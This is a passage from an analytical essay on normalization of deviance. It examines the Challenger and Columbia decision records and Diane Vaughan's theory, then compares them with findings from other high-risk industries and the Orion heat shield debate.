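The demand for procedure also mattered, because group members who had followed every step felt they had done what safety required. Vaughan also pointed out that NASA stopped flying for faults that looked clearly dangerous, such as a cracked fuel duct in a main engine. Schedule pressure therefore had the most effect on ambiguous problems, which the shuttle seemed to be surviving.

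Structural secrecy, the third mechanism, explains why nobody outside the group intervened. The lowest review involved day-long arguments and thick packages of charts, but by the top review these had been reduced to ten minutes and two pages. NASA's internal safety staff depended on the agency for funding and authority, while its outside safety panel visited only occasionally and saw the problems that NASA's engineers had already marked as serious. Rules that sent more paper to more people did not help much, because recipients could not read it all.

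### The teleconference of 27 January 1986

NASA called off the launch on 27 January because of high winds and rescheduled it for 9:38 the next morning. On the afternoon of the 27th, Ebeling called Thiokol's engineers together in Utah because the forecast was far below any temperature at which the boosters had flown. McDonald, who was at the launch site in Florida, obtained the forecast temperatures, which were about 22°F before dawn and 26°F at launch.

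In a first call at 5:45 pm, Judson Lovingood, Marshall's deputy shuttle projects manager, heard a recommendation to delay and suggested alerting Aldrich at Level II. But his superior, Stanley Reinartz, heard only questions that needed more study and decided not to tell Aldrich.

The main call began at 8:45 pm and connected 34 people in Utah, Alabama and Florida. In testimony to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, Boisjoly described an argument about how quickly the O-rings would seal. Tests had shown that an O-ring could keep contact with the metal for the first 170 milliseconds after ignition. Between 170 and 330 milliseconds, as the joint opened, the chance of sealing was much lower. Cold would thicken the grease and harden the rubber, and Boisjoly compared sealing the joint with hardened rubber to pushing a brick into a crack instead of a sponge. A primary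 ring that sealed slowly might let gas through until the secondary ring could no longer seal.

Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president for engineering, presented the engineers' conclusion that NASA should not launch below 53°F, the temperature of flight 51-C. Their main evidence was the jet-black grease found in two joints after that flight, the coldest launch until then.

Marshall's managers replied that the evidence was mixed. Flight 61-A had blow-by at 75°F. *The Challenger Accident*, a chapter in NASA's history of the Marshall center, adds that four motors test-fired at between 47 and 52°F had none. The engineers answered that the soot on 61-A was lighter, and that workers had packed the putty in the test motors in a way that was impossible on a flight motor. When someone asked Boisjoly to quantify the danger, he said he could not, and knew only that colder was "away from goodness".

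Mulloy objected that NASA had no launch rule for joint temperature and that Thiokol was proposing one the day before a launch. He asked whether Thiokol wanted him to wait until April. George Hardy, Marshall's deputy director of science and engineering, said he was appalled by the recommendation but that he would not launch against it.

Joe Kilminster, who ran Thiokol's booster programmes, then asked for five minutes off the call, which became thirty. Arnold Thompson, another engineer, sketched the joint for the managers, and Boisjoly showed them photographs of the soot. Both stopped when they saw the managers were not persuaded. Jerald Mason, the senior vice president, said it had to be a management decision and told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Mason later cited the earlier tests in which a damaged O-ring had still sealed. Four vice presidents, including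 Lund, agreed to recommend launching.

Meanwhile McDonald was arguing with Mulloy in Florida. McDonald thought Thiokol had qualified the motor only down to 40°F. Mulloy answered that the limit referred to the average temperature of the propellant, which was 55°F. McDonald called this "asinine", because hours of extreme cold would barely change the temperature of so large a mass of fuel.

At about 11 pm Kilminster read out the new recommendation. Reinartz asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke. McDonald told Retro Report that he refused to sign the recommendation, so Kilminster signed it. Half an hour later Mulloy and Reinartz telephoned Aldrich about ice and the ships that would recover the boosters, but did not mention the O-rings.

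Nobody on the call had plotted O-ring damage against temperature for all 24 previous flights. According to *The Challenger Accident*, 20 of them launched at 66°F or above, and only three of those had field-joint problems. All four colder flights had problems. The plot could not have shown how a joint would behave at 26°F, but it would have met the managers' demand for numbers much better than a comparison of two flights.

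Vaughan sees the same three mechanisms at work that evening. The engineers set themselves a deadline, because expensive launch preparations would begin at midnight. They divided up the charts and faxed them without checking them together, and NASA's managers found errors that weakened the argument. The managers then attacked the analysis as they would any weak one, although Vaughan accepts that they were unusually harsh. During the break, people in Alabama and Florida expected Thiokol to insist on a delay. The engineers in Utah did not know this, and after the break nobody at the other sites knew those engineers still objected.

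In Vaughan's view, the participants failed by following normal practice in a situation it did not suit. Demanding rigorous numbers protects a crew when someone argues that it is safe to launch, but it makes the launch harder to stop when someone argues for delay.

### Poor communication or a knowing gamble?

If the Presidential Commission was right to blame poor communication, the people with the authority to stop the launch would have done so if they had been properly informed. William Lucas, Marshall's director, testified that he would have objected if he had known how many of Thiokol's engineers opposed the flight. Reinartz admitted that he had chosen not to take the matter to Level II. At Marshall, Ben Powers told his boss that he supported Thiokol completely and that it was too cold to launch, but his objection went no further.

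Vaughan replies that Mulloy and Reinartz followed the reporting rules. Mulloy testified that the launch had broken no criterion and needed no waiver, so the question belonged at Level III, where the two sides had settled it. That argument depends on Mulloy's reading of the 40°F limit, which McDonald had disputed the night before the launch.

Vaughan also criticised the Commission's choice of witnesses. Fifteen working engineers took part in the teleconference, and the Commission called only the seven who opposed the launch. This undermines the picture of cautious engineers facing reckless managers. It undermines the finding about communication less, because testimony from the other eight would not have changed the fact that nobody told Aldrich. No one can check Lucas's answer about what he would have done, which he gave after seven people had died.

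Many people judged the managers more harshly, concluding from the Commission's evidence that they knew the danger and took the risk to protect the schedule. Vaughan calls this the "amoral calculator" explanation. It implies that the managers thought the risk was serious, weighed it against the consequences of delay, and had reason to hide what they knew.

Mulloy's remark about April fits this explanation, and so does Thiokol's commercial position. In December 1985 NASA announced rules for bringing in a second manufacturer for the booster motors. *The Challenger Accident* argues that this threat to Thiokol's monopoly gave its managers a reason to please Marshall during contract negotiations in January, and that the Commission overlooked it. But Thiokol's contract also penalised the company for a launch failure. Hardy's refusal to override the contractor is hard to explain if he was determined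 to launch, and the booster engineers had also caused a two-month delay in the past.

The theory of the calculating manager is also less secure as a general explanation of misconduct. Vaughan cites a 1989 review of 17 cases of misconduct in public bodies, in which the criminologist Peter Grabosky found careful weighing of costs and benefits in only two.

Vaughan thinks schedule pressure worked earlier and less visibly, by influencing what seemed reasonable before anyone consciously weighed the risks. This is plausible but difficult to test, because such pressure leaves little trace in documents. A manager who knowingly lowered his standards to protect the schedule could have written the same memo as one who never noticed that his standards had moved. The record is strong evidence that managers did not expect a disaster, but weaker evidence against the possibility that they preferred not to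 find out how bad the odds were.

### Groupthink and power

Groupthink is the psychologist Irving Janis's term for decisions in which a group's desire for agreement keeps it from seriously considering the alternatives. The theory predicts a close-knit group, members who censor their own doubts, and little planning in case the group is wrong. *The Challenger Accident* calls the teleconference a classic case, and the silence after Reinartz's final question fits the theory. So does the behaviour of Keith Coates at Marshall, who had worried about the cold but said afterwards that he did not "lay down on the tracks" because he had no formal responsibility.

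The rest of the evening fits groupthink less well. The participants worked for two organisations in three states, and they argued over some 14 charts for about two hours. In Vaughan's account, people kept quiet because of professional rules about who was entitled to speak, rather than a wish for harmony. Mulloy himself told a Senate committee that NASA "got into a group-think", but went on to say that NASA had seen the problem, recognised it, tested it and concluded that it was an acceptable risk, which is very close to Vaughan's sequence.

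Charles Perrow, a sociologist who studied accidents in complex technologies, objected that Vaughan explained the decision by culture when she should have explained it by power. On this view, rank settles a disagreement, whatever the people in the room believe. The caucus in Utah strongly supports this view. About ten engineers were present, the two who spoke up opposed the launch, and four vice presidents made the decision. Boisjoly testified that nobody asked him to help with the final charts. At Marshall, Powers explained his silence by saying that "you don't override your chain of command".

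Vaughan would have to answer that culture and power are not separate. She treats deference to rank as something engineers learn in their training and at work, and in *System Effects* she even criticised the Commission for not mentioning managers' power over engineers. Her stronger point is that managers and engineers had agreed for years that the joint was an acceptable risk, so rank cannot explain why they accepted it.

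Still, engineers can sign a chart because they have given up on objecting. Ray and Miller had objected strongly to the joint in the late 1970s, and Marshall's managers had accepted Thiokol's design anyway. Engineers who had watched that happen may have learned which objections were worth making. Power seems to explain the half-hour caucus better than culture does, though Vaughan better explains why the managers thought they were approving an ordinary risk.

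### The engineers' own accounts

Boisjoly and McDonald both testified that Marshall had reversed the burden of proof. Normally Thiokol had to show that its boosters were ready to fly, but that night it had to show that they were not. If Boisjoly and McDonald were right, the managers used the usual safety review against the people raising the alarm, which goes beyond failing to notice the danger.

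Lund, who changed his vote, described the same reversal and said he did not recognise it until days later. Mulloy denied it and said that Thiokol itself had asked for the break. Frank Adams, a Marshall engineer, said the questioning was no different from what he had heard thousands of times. All these witnesses had reputations to protect, so notes made at the time are especially valuable. William Riehl, a materials engineer at Marshall, wrote in his notes that it was strange to see Marshall want to fly when Thiokol did not.

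Vaughan can accept the reversal, because it follows from applying a procedure for testing launch recommendations to a recommendation not to launch. Boisjoly rejected her account of the people involved. When she sent the manuscript to those she had interviewed, he told her, "You make us sound like puppets." Most interviewees corrected minor facts, and nobody else disputed the interpretation.

Boisjoly had a point, because he and Thompson belonged to the same engineering culture as the colleagues who stayed silent, yet they spoke up. McDonald refused to sign. Vaughan's mechanisms may explain why dissent was difficult, but not why these people dissented and others did not. But Boisjoly's testimony supports her account of deference. He told the Presidential Commission that managers had the right to make a decision after hearing an engineer, and that he had seen no point in doing anything further.

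### What a single case can establish

If Vaughan's reading of the rules is correct, the Challenger case is a counterexample to the idea that a disaster on this scale must involve misconduct. Her study also strongly supports the claim that normalization happened at NASA. She kept the decisions in their original order, and the written reasons for them show that people used earlier approvals to justify later ones.

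The study is much weaker on how much each mechanism contributed. Budget pressure, engineering habits and filtered reports were all present throughout the period, and there was no comparable case in which one of them was absent. The study also can't show how often normalization leads to disaster, because Vaughan chose the boosters on the basis that one had failed. Every part of the shuttle carried accepted risks, and most of them never destroyed anything.

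Even the documents are open to interpretation. According to Vaughan, Ray's memo of October 1977 called the option of making no change "unacceptable", but the Commission took the word to describe the joint's design. *The Challenger Accident* interprets the same memo as rejecting the shims. If readers disagree about one word in a memo, they can disagree far more about what a whole organisation believed. The people Vaughan interviewed approved of her account, but that does not settle the matter, because her book cleared several of them of wrongdoing.

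Vaughan ended the 1996 book by warning that the same system would produce another accident, and NASA lost Columbia seven years later. The prediction is only modest evidence for her explanation, because she gave no date and any shuttle accident with similar causes would have fulfilled it. A better test is whether the mechanisms are missing in organisations that handle danger well. She later took up that kind of comparison by studying air traffic control, which a note in Sociologica (Vaughan 2024) describes as her "negative case", a system that mostly gets things right.

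## The Columbia record: how foam strikes were reviewed and accepted

NASA never withdrew its rule that no debris should come off the critical zone of the external tank. Debris still damaged the orbiter on every flight, according to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003). Of the 79 missions with pictures that could show foam loss, 65 lost foam. After each bad strike, reviewers had to justify flying again, and over two decades they accepted weaker justifications.

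### Repaired tiles, 1981 to 1988

Workers replaced more than 300 tiles after Columbia's first flight, STS-1, in April 1981. Engineers said afterwards that it would have been hard to clear the launch if they had known how much debris the tank would produce. Five years later, Arnold Aldrich cited foam loss to the Presidential Commission as an example of how well the shuttle programme managed risk. Pieces up to a foot long had come off a series of four or five tanks, he said, and a camera had confirmed that they were damaging the orbiter. Managers wanted to keep launching, so they discussed how much damage they could accept and repair.

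Some of the largest pieces of foam came from the left bipod ramp. In June 1983, STS-7 lost a 19-by-12-inch piece of it, the first known loss from that spot. NASA logged an In-Flight Anomaly, but at the next Flight Readiness Review the orbiter's managers reported the anomaly closed because workers had repaired the tiles. The papers for that review did not mention correcting the foam loss that caused the damage.

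The worst debris strike before Columbia's last flight came in December 1988, on STS-27R, when insulation from the nose cap of a booster, rather than foam, hit Atlantis. Mission Control asked the crew to inspect the damage the next day with a camera on the shuttle's robotic arm. The commander, Robert Gibson, later said the orbiter looked as if someone had "blasted" it with a shotgun. Atlantis landed with 707 dings, 298 of them more than an inch across, and one tile missing. The missing tile happened to cover a thick aluminium plate over an antenna. Gibson told the board that without the plate, the heat of re-entry might have burned through.

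NASA fixed the cause by changing the nose-cap material and closed the anomaly. The STS-27R investigation team also recommended looking for ways to eliminate debris at its source and noted that better records would make trends easier to follow. The board found that NASA did not improve its monitoring.

### A label for every strike, 1990 to 2000

In 1990 Elisabeth Paté-Cornell and Paul Fischbeck estimated the chance of losing an orbiter through tile failure at about one in 1,000 per mission, with debris responsible for about 40 per cent of that risk. About 85 per cent of the risk came from 15 per cent of the tile area, so NASA could have concentrated on protecting a small part of the orbiter. NASA praised the study, but the board thought the agency had not made full use of the results.

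Reviewers continued to classify strikes one at a time. When STS-32R lost bipod foam in January 1990, engineers blamed gas trapped under the foam and poked small vent holes to release it. Later tests suggested that the foam loss might have other causes. After STS-35, in December 1990, the tank's managers closed an anomaly by calling foam loss "not a safety-of-flight concern". Staff also began to describe foam damage as a "turnaround" issue, meaning one to be repaired between flights.

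STS-42 lost two large pieces of foam in January 1992. NASA launched the next mission, STS-45, in March without closing the anomaly, the first time it had done so after a foam loss. STS-45 returned with two gouges in a carbon-carbon panel on the front edge of its right wing, the larger nearly two inches long. NASA closed the anomaly for the gouges as unexplained but "most likely orbital debris", although its safety office was still expressing concern two days before the next launch. Laboratory tests later found man-made metals in the panel but did not establish their source. The gouges are poor evidence about foam, but they showed that the panels could be damaged in service.

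In June 1992, STS-50 lost a piece of bipod foam measuring about 26 by 10 inches and returned with the largest area of tile damage in the shuttle's history. Two NASA offices closed the matter in different ways. The Integration Office, which handled how the parts of the shuttle affected one another, called the damage an "accepted flight risk", while the tank's managers said that foam loss was not a flight or safety issue. Only the Integration Office acknowledged a threat. Nobody reconciled the two positions, and both reappeared ten years later.

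By 1993 reviewers were closing foam anomalies as "in-family", meaning that they resembled problems NASA had seen before. NASA had introduced the label after Challenger so that unfamiliar problems would get more attention, which meant that familiar problems got less, however serious they were. Reviewers also missed foam losses from the bipod area on STS-52 and STS-62, which NASA found only in 2003, when the board asked it to search its pictures.

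NASA tried to stop the foam coming off. After STS-87, in November 1997, inspectors counted 109 dings larger than an inch and classified the damage as "out of family". Engineers traced part of the increase to a new gas used to make the sprayed foam, then thinned and vented the foam on the affected panels over nine more flights. They closed the anomaly after STS-101, when they considered the shedding to be at an "acceptable level". The board noted that this was the level before STS-87. NASA was now judging foam loss against the usual amount, although its written rule still allowed none.

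### The STS-112 strike and its missing anomaly

On 7 October 2002, 33 seconds after STS-112 lifted off, a piece of foam about 4 by 5 by 12 inches broke off the left bipod ramp and hit a ring on one of the boosters, leaving a dent three inches deep in the ring's insulation. The specialists who studied launch pictures recommended classifying the loss as an In-Flight Anomaly, as NASA had done with every other bipod loss it had noticed. The Program Requirements Control Board, which decided such matters, refused. Its chairman, the shuttle programme manager Ron Dittemore, instead gave the tank's managers an "action", or task, to find the cause and propose a remedy.

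NASA had to resolve an anomaly, or show that it was harmless, before the next launch, whereas an action only needed a due date. NASA set the due date for the action on the foam loss as 5 December, after STS-113's planned launch on 10 November, and then postponed it until after STS-107 was due back. Two missions could therefore fly before anyone explained the foam loss. STS-113 launched at night, so nobody knows whether it shed foam too.

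The schedule gave managers a reason to avoid a delay. STS-113 was due to bring home a crew from the International Space Station, and a launch after early December would have kept them in orbit beyond their agreed limit of 180 days. NASA had also promised to launch Node 2, a section of the station, by 19 February 2004, and meeting that date required ten flights in less than 16 months. Headquarters sent managers a screensaver that counted down to the date.

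Senior NASA officials denied that there was undue schedule pressure. The board believed the workforce, who thought there was, but concluded only that the schedule "may have begun to influence" particular decisions. NASA had grounded the whole fleet that summer for a technical problem it considered dangerous. As before Challenger, schedule pressure seems to have mattered most when managers already thought a problem was minor.

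### The argument for flying STS-113

At the STS-113 Flight Readiness Review on 31 October, Jerry Smelser, the external tank project manager, presented the case for launching. He argued that foam loss had never been a safety-of-flight issue and that more than 100 tanks had flown with only three documented cases of significant loss from a bipod ramp. Otherwise, he relied almost entirely on showing that nothing had changed.

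| Claim on the slides | Problem with the claim |
|---|---|
| NASA had not changed the way it finished the bipod ramp since STS-54 | The board found this false, because the ramp's design had changed by the 76th tank |
| Foam had not yet caused "safety of flight" damage in 112 flights | Earlier orbiters had survived foam strikes, but this did not establish how large a strike one could survive |
| There had been no change of design, process or equipment over the last 60 tanks | The board found this false for the same reason |
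| Workers with more than 20 years' experience had made all the ramps | Their experience did not make another loss less likely, and they had made the ramp that had just failed |
| Applying the foam took craftsmanship and followed validated processes | The board later had unused ramps cut open and found hidden defects |
| Inspection and handling had not changed | The same inspection had passed the ramp on STS-112 |
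| The probability of losing ramp foam was no higher and no lower than before | The next flight was therefore just as likely to lose foam as earlier ones |
| The tank was safe to fly, with no new concerns and no added risk | Nobody had analysed how large the existing risk was |

Even if every claim on the slides had been true, they would have shown only that STS-113 was as likely to shed foam as STS-112, which had just shed some. NASA's headquarters safety office supported the launch by estimating a 99 per cent chance that the foam would stay on, an estimate the board called "sleight-of-hand".

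At the review, Bryan O'Connor, NASA's head of safety, questioned the argument, and one engineering manager later recalled that reviewers had "severely wire brushed" the tank's managers for saying that foam had never been a safety issue. The participants changed the label to "accepted risk" and signed the certificate for launch. According to the same manager, O'Connor also asked for an assessment of the foam hazard. But NASA launched STS-113 and then STS-107 without updating its hazard report or changing the tank. Its procedure for updating a hazard analysis covered changes to a part, but not unexpected performance.

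The STS-112 foam loss was classified as an action rather than an anomaly, so the rules did not require anyone to discuss it at the next review. It does not appear in the readiness papers for STS-107.

### The strike on Columbia

Columbia launched on STS-107 on 16 January 2003. Just under 82 seconds into the flight, a large piece of foam from the left bipod ramp hit the orbiter's left wing. Photo specialists noticed the strike the next morning. They had never seen such a large piece hit an orbiter so late in ascent, and no camera had a clear view of the impact. One camera that might have helped was out of focus because staff had not maintained its lens properly.

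That afternoon, before any analysis had begun, managers at NASA and its contractor United Space Alliance recorded that they had little concern about the strike. Engineers at Boeing, another contractor, worked through the holiday weekend and produced estimates of the foam's size and speed that later proved very accurate. Contractor staff had classified the strike as out of family, so standing procedures called for the engineers studying it to form a "Tiger Team", with defined duties and direct links to management. Instead they became a Debris Assessment Team, and managers gave them little guidance beyond a date for their results.

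The team estimated the damage with a formula called Crater, which predicted how deep a projectile would dig into a tile from the projectile's size, density and speed and the tile's strength. Engineers had checked Crater in tests with projectiles of up to 3 cubic inches, but the foam was about 1,200 cubic inches. Crater predicted a hole deeper than the tile itself. The team discounted this result because Crater had overestimated damage in the small-scale tests and did not account for the denser layer at the bottom of each tile.

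The team also discounted a prediction of damage to the carbon-carbon panels on the wing's front edge. A second formula, based on tests with ice, predicted that debris would penetrate a panel if it struck at more than 15 degrees, and one scenario had the foam hitting at 21 degrees. The team judged that the foam would not get through because it was lighter than ice. Both arguments were reasonable guesses, but the team had no test of a piece of foam this large to support them.

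The STS-113 decision also affected what managers asked. On 21 January Linda Ham, who chaired the Mission Management Team and had attended that review, told the team they could do little about the strike during the flight. She was more interested in whether the earlier case for flying had been sound, because she would be responsible for launching the next mission, STS-114. After rereading the slides, she wrote to Dittemore, "Rationale was lousy then and still is".

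Ham had noticed that the argument was weak but still accepted its conclusion. The next day she asked two managers whether foam was simply too light to cause dangerous damage. Lambert Austin, who ran the shuttle's systems integration office, replied "NO" and listed the carbon-carbon panels among the most critical areas. Calvin Schomburg, a tile expert, agreed that a large enough piece could destroy the orbiter, but he expected only a gouge like those on earlier flights. Schomburg was not an expert on the panels, and managers did not ask anyone who was. Senior managers therefore knew that a foam strike could be fatal, but their past experience persuaded them that this one was not.

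### The refused pictures

Engineers wanted to replace these guesses with photographs of the wing, which US military cameras might have been able to take. They made three separate requests:

- On 17 January Bob Page, who led the picture specialists, asked Wayne Hale, a shuttle manager in Florida.
- On 21 January Bob White, a manager at United Space Alliance, telephoned Austin on behalf of employees on the Debris Assessment Team.
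- Later that day Rodney Rocha, the team's co-chair, e-mailed his own engineering managers in Houston to ask whether they could "petition (beg)" for outside help.

On 22 January Hale contacted the Defense Department, which began to look for suitable cameras. NASA cancelled the request within 90 minutes. Ham had asked several managers whether they had a "requirement" for pictures, and none did. She never asked the Debris Assessment Team, and later said she had not known that its members wanted pictures. According to notes the board obtained, Ham argued that nothing could be done even if the pictures showed damage. Managers also doubted that the pictures would be good enough, although nobody in charge of the mission had the security clearance to know what the cameras could do.

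Some team members heard about the cancellation that afternoon and took it as a refusal of their own request. United Space Alliance had told the team's other co-chair that NASA would seek pictures only for a "mandatory need". When the board later asked what this meant, most team members shrugged. The team had to show that the damage was dangerous before it could get the pictures it wanted for assessing the danger. Rocha wrote an e-mail calling the decision "bordering on irresponsible" but did not send it, because he did not want to go over his managers' heads.

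On 23 January Mission Control told the crew about the strike in case a reporter asked, calling it otherwise "not even worth mentioning". The next morning so many engineers came to hear the team's findings that some stood in the hallway. The presenters stressed the uncertainties but concluded that their analysis did not show a danger to the flight. An hour later Don McCormack, who managed the engineering support room, summarised this for Ham's team in a few minutes without the charts. He mentioned "a lot of uncertainty". Ham asked whether the damage would only mean repairs after landing, and he agreed. The official minutes omitted the discussion.

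By 27 January Rocha and the other engineers had accepted that there was no safety issue, although many still wanted pictures. Two engineers elsewhere in NASA arranged simulations of a landing with two flat tyres, but their worries never reached Ham's team. On 29 January a senior official agreed to accept Defense Department pictures only if taking them did not interfere with other work, and none were taken. Columbia broke up during re-entry on 1 February, after hot gas entered the damaged wing.

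The belief that nothing could be done was probably wrong. A later NASA study for the board concluded that Columbia's crew could have lasted until 15 February by saving supplies. Workers could have prepared Atlantis for launch by 10 February without skipping necessary tests, and its crew could have brought Columbia's seven astronauts home. The plan would have worked only if NASA had discovered the damage within the first week and the preparations had gone smoothly, and it would have exposed another crew to the same kind of tank. A repair in orbit was much less promising. Managers had not explored either option when they decided that pictures would be useless.

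### Why the reforms after Challenger did not hold

NASA had taken the Presidential Commission's report seriously, spending 32 months redesigning the booster joint before flying again. Vaughan lists many other changes: staff reviewed every item on the critical list, built systems to track anomalies and trends, let engineers attend all levels of the Flight Readiness Review, and brought astronauts into management. NASA also moved control of the programme to its headquarters and promised to treat the shuttle as an experimental vehicle.

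The Commission wanted NASA's safety office to have direct authority across the agency and independence from the programmes it checked. According to a chapter of *Report Volume I*, NASA created the office in 1986 without that authority and left safety staff at the space centres dependent on those programmes for money. The General Accounting Office, which audited government agencies for Congress, concluded in 1990 that NASA still lacked an independent and effective safety organisation. NASA did not centralise funding for safety staff.

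Budget cuts undid more of the reforms. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Why The Accident Occurred* (2003), the part of its report about NASA as an organisation, reports that the shuttle programme's purchasing power fell 40 per cent over a decade. In 1996 NASA began handing most shuttle operations to a contractor, United Space Alliance. NASA dropped tens of thousands of government inspections and lost many of the engineers who could have judged the contractor's work. In 1999 an independent team warned that the programme was using past success to justify greater risk, a warning that also fits Smelser's slides from three years later.

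Vaughan argues that the Commission did not address part of the cause. It blamed NASA's leaders for schedule pressure and cuts in safety staff, but did not trace these to the White House and Congress, which set the budget. It also did not identify NASA's culture as something to change. Organisations often drift back to old habits after a crisis, and Vaughan says it is impossible to know how much of the decline at NASA was due to this. The 87 missions that NASA flew safely before Columbia's last launch would have made even well-designed reforms harder to sustain.

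### Two accidents compared

Sally Ride, who served on both accident investigations, spoke of "echoes" of Challenger in Columbia. In both cases, reviewers treated the first damage they accepted as a precedent, then added worse damage to the experience base, which the Columbia board compared to an elastic waistband. Both shuttles flew soon after an unusually strong warning, the cold launch of 51-C before Challenger and the STS-112 foam strike before Columbia. Engineers had to prove that the shuttle was unsafe, and they said nothing when a senior manager asked whether anyone had anything to add.

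The Challenger and Columbia decisions took very different forms. The Challenger teleconference lasted one evening, while Columbia's engineers had 16 days and exchanged e-mails across several centres. No safety staff took part in the Challenger call. In 2003 they attended the important meetings but mostly listened. Thiokol's engineers had recommended against launching Challenger, whereas Columbia's engineers asked for information and, when they did not get it, endorsed an analysis they knew to be uncertain.

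The foam and O-ring histories also differed. NASA had expected from the start to replace damaged tiles and had budgeted for it, so foam strikes fitted easily into routine maintenance. The board found no series of increasingly worried memos like those that booster engineers such as Ray and Boisjoly wrote before Challenger, which makes the foam history a clearer case of shared acceptance.

But the foam record fits less well with Vaughan's claim that NASA followed its own rules. Ham's team met five times during the mission although the rules required daily meetings, and the board listed decision-making outside the rules among the causes of the accident. Managers also broke with their own practice when they refused to log the STS-112 anomaly. Yet they expected engineers to use the proper channels and show a formal requirement for pictures.

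The board sometimes made the Challenger and Columbia cases look more alike than they were. NASA raised the booster joint from Criticality 1R to Criticality 1 in 1982, but the board wrote that NASA had demoted it from 1 to 1R before Challenger, as if the joint's official rating had fallen like foam's.

Vaughan worked on the board's staff, and the comparison sorts foam strikes into her own categories of mixed, weak and routine signals. Columbia therefore shows that her theory can describe a second accident, but does not test the theory independently. The slides, e-mails and meeting transcripts don't depend on her interpretation, though. A critic who rejected her theory would still have to explain why NASA's managers took the lack of dangerous foam damage on earlier flights as a reason to launch again without knowing why the foam came off.

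## Comparisons across industries, including AI developers

Both shuttle accidents happened at NASA, and Vaughan helped to explain both. If normalization of deviance is a general process, it should also appear in organisations outside spaceflight. Researchers have looked for it, usually after something had gone wrong, in hospitals, on oil rigs, on railways and, most recently, in companies that develop AI.

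### Thirty-three studies of other industries

Sedlar, Irwin and colleagues (2023), in *A qualitative systematic review on the application of the normalization of deviance*, compared how researchers had used the idea across high-risk industries. In February 2021 they searched four academic databases and found 147 papers. They excluded papers that were off topic, covered industries where physical safety was not at stake, or applied the idea too vaguely to analyse. They also excluded 20 papers whose full text they could not obtain and four that discussed only the space shuttle. Of the remaining 33, fourteen concerned healthcare and nine concerned energy, chemicals and similar process industries. The others covered railways, aviation, firefighting, food processing or industry in general.

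The first author labelled the passages about normalization by theme, and the team merged the labels into seven factors. Four describe the organisation: production pressure, leadership, culture, and the design of procedures and workplaces. The other three are a fading sense of risk, a lack of bad consequences, and the response to early warnings. In their model, people depart from a procedure, nothing bad happens, and nobody acts on the near misses (events that could have ended in disaster but did not). The departure then becomes the starting point for the next one.

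Production pressure came up in 11 of the 14 healthcare papers. A fading sense of risk came up in eight of the nine process-industry papers but in only three of the healthcare ones. Sedlar and colleagues suggest that medical staff may hide risky practices more because medicine tends to hold individuals responsible. The difference may also arise because people who write about hospitals use different words.

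Most of the examples are shortcuts. Clinicians disconnected patients' monitors before the patients had fully woken from anaesthesia, to free the operating room sooner. Firefighters skipped safety checks before entering damaged buildings. On some railway journeys, drivers met only caution signals and came to heed them less. These cases fit the popular meaning of normalization better than Vaughan's. NASA's engineers documented the O-ring damage, analysed it and signed a form, whereas a nurse who unplugs a monitor early usually writes nothing. The papers therefore provide better evidence that harmless departures become habits than that formal reviews come to approve them.

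The studies that Sedlar and colleagues reviewed were weak. Twenty-one relied on secondary data, and several of the rest were case studies. The reviewers did not grade the papers for quality, because the usual tools do not suit conceptual work. They treated a paper's presence in the databases as good enough, and only one person did the coding.

The coding is also circular in a way that a second coder would not have fixed. Vaughan wrote about production pressure, so authors applying her idea look for it, and a reviewer who codes their papers using the same theory finds it again. The counts show how often authors mentioned a factor, but not how often it had an effect. Sedlar and colleagues call their model preliminary and untested, and ask for experiments.

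### Evidence drawn from accidents

Many of these papers studied cases that ended in harm. One analysed 34 malpractice claims, another 54 accidents in the food industry, and another the loss of the oil rig Ocean Ranger. Choosing cases because they ended badly is selection on the outcome, and it leaves accepted anomalies that did no harm out of the sample.

Suppose nurses in every hospital silence a certain alarm when the ward is busy. Every accident file will then record a silenced alarm, and an investigator may well conclude that silencing it causes accidents, because nobody opens a file on the wards where nurses silenced the same alarm and no patient was harmed. *Rethinking learning from incidents in healthcare* proposes using electronic medical records to check how common a practice is across settings before calling it a deviation. One of the oil and gas papers in the 2023 review goes further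 and states that shortcuts rarely cause serious safety problems and often help a company meet its targets.

This objection barely weakens the history of the O-rings, because the documents show in order how each approval led to the next. It matters much more for the claims that normalization usually ends in disaster and that conditions such as schedule pressure predict in which organisations it will. Testing those claims requires accepted anomalies that turned out well.

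### The Orion heat shield

NASA provided a case for comparison in April 2026. Orion, the capsule that carries astronauts around the Moon in NASA's Artemis programme, has a heat shield made of 186 blocks of Avcoat, a material designed to char and wear away during re-entry. When Artemis I, an uncrewed test flight, returned in late 2022, charred material had broken off the shield in more than 100 places, some over an inch deep. Spaceflight Now's *NASA confident Artemis 2 heat shield will protect crew during re-entry* quotes the agency's inspector general, who wrote that the material had worn away "differently than NASA engineers predicted". This was an anomaly in the same sense as the first O-ring erosion.

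Although the Orion capsule had landed safely, NASA spent about two years investigating why its heat shield had cracked. During its return, Orion had dipped into the upper atmosphere, risen out of it and entered again, which gave it a longer range. NASA found that heating slowed between the two dips while the shield's Avcoat material kept producing gas. Most of the material was not permeable, so the gas could not escape, and the pressure cracked the shield. Ground tests before the flight had missed this because they used higher heating rates, which made the charred layer porous and let the gas out.

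Two findings supported this explanation. Engineers reproduced the cracking in an arc jet, a machine that blasts samples with extremely hot gas, once they matched the milder heating of the real flight. They also found that the few permeable patches on the Artemis I shield had not cracked. They ran 121 tests and cut about 200 samples from the shield. An independent team led by Paul Hill, a former shuttle flight director, reviewed the work for three months and agreed on the cause.

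The shield for Artemis II, the first flight with a crew, had the same fault. *NASA's Readiness for the Artemis II Crewed Mission to Lunar Orbit* (NASA Office of Inspector General, 2024) reports that engineers were still deciding whether to redesign the shield or change the capsule's path through the atmosphere. NASA chose to keep the shield and bring the capsule in more steeply, to reduce its time in the conditions that had caused the cracking. Its teams agreed unanimously that they could develop an "acceptable flight rationale", wording similar to that in the Shuttle booster charts.

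The schedule played a part. According to Scientific American's *NASA’s Artemis II moon mission engulfed by debate*, by the time the inspector general reported in 2024, NASA could no longer replace the heat shield without a long delay or extra cost, and the mission was already years late.

Several experts objected. Charles Camarda, a former astronaut and NASA research scientist who flew on the first shuttle mission after Columbia, wanted NASA to try the new path without a crew first. In FOX 35 Orlando's *'Bad behaviors': Former NASA astronaut worried about Artemis II mission safety*, he said the agency's approach had "echoes of Challenger and Columbia". He told TechSpot that NASA's computer model of the cracking was "simplistic" because it could show when a crack would start but not the stresses that would make it grow. Ed Pope, a heat shield engineer, thought the mission would probably succeed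 but put the risk of the shield failing between one in five and one in 50.

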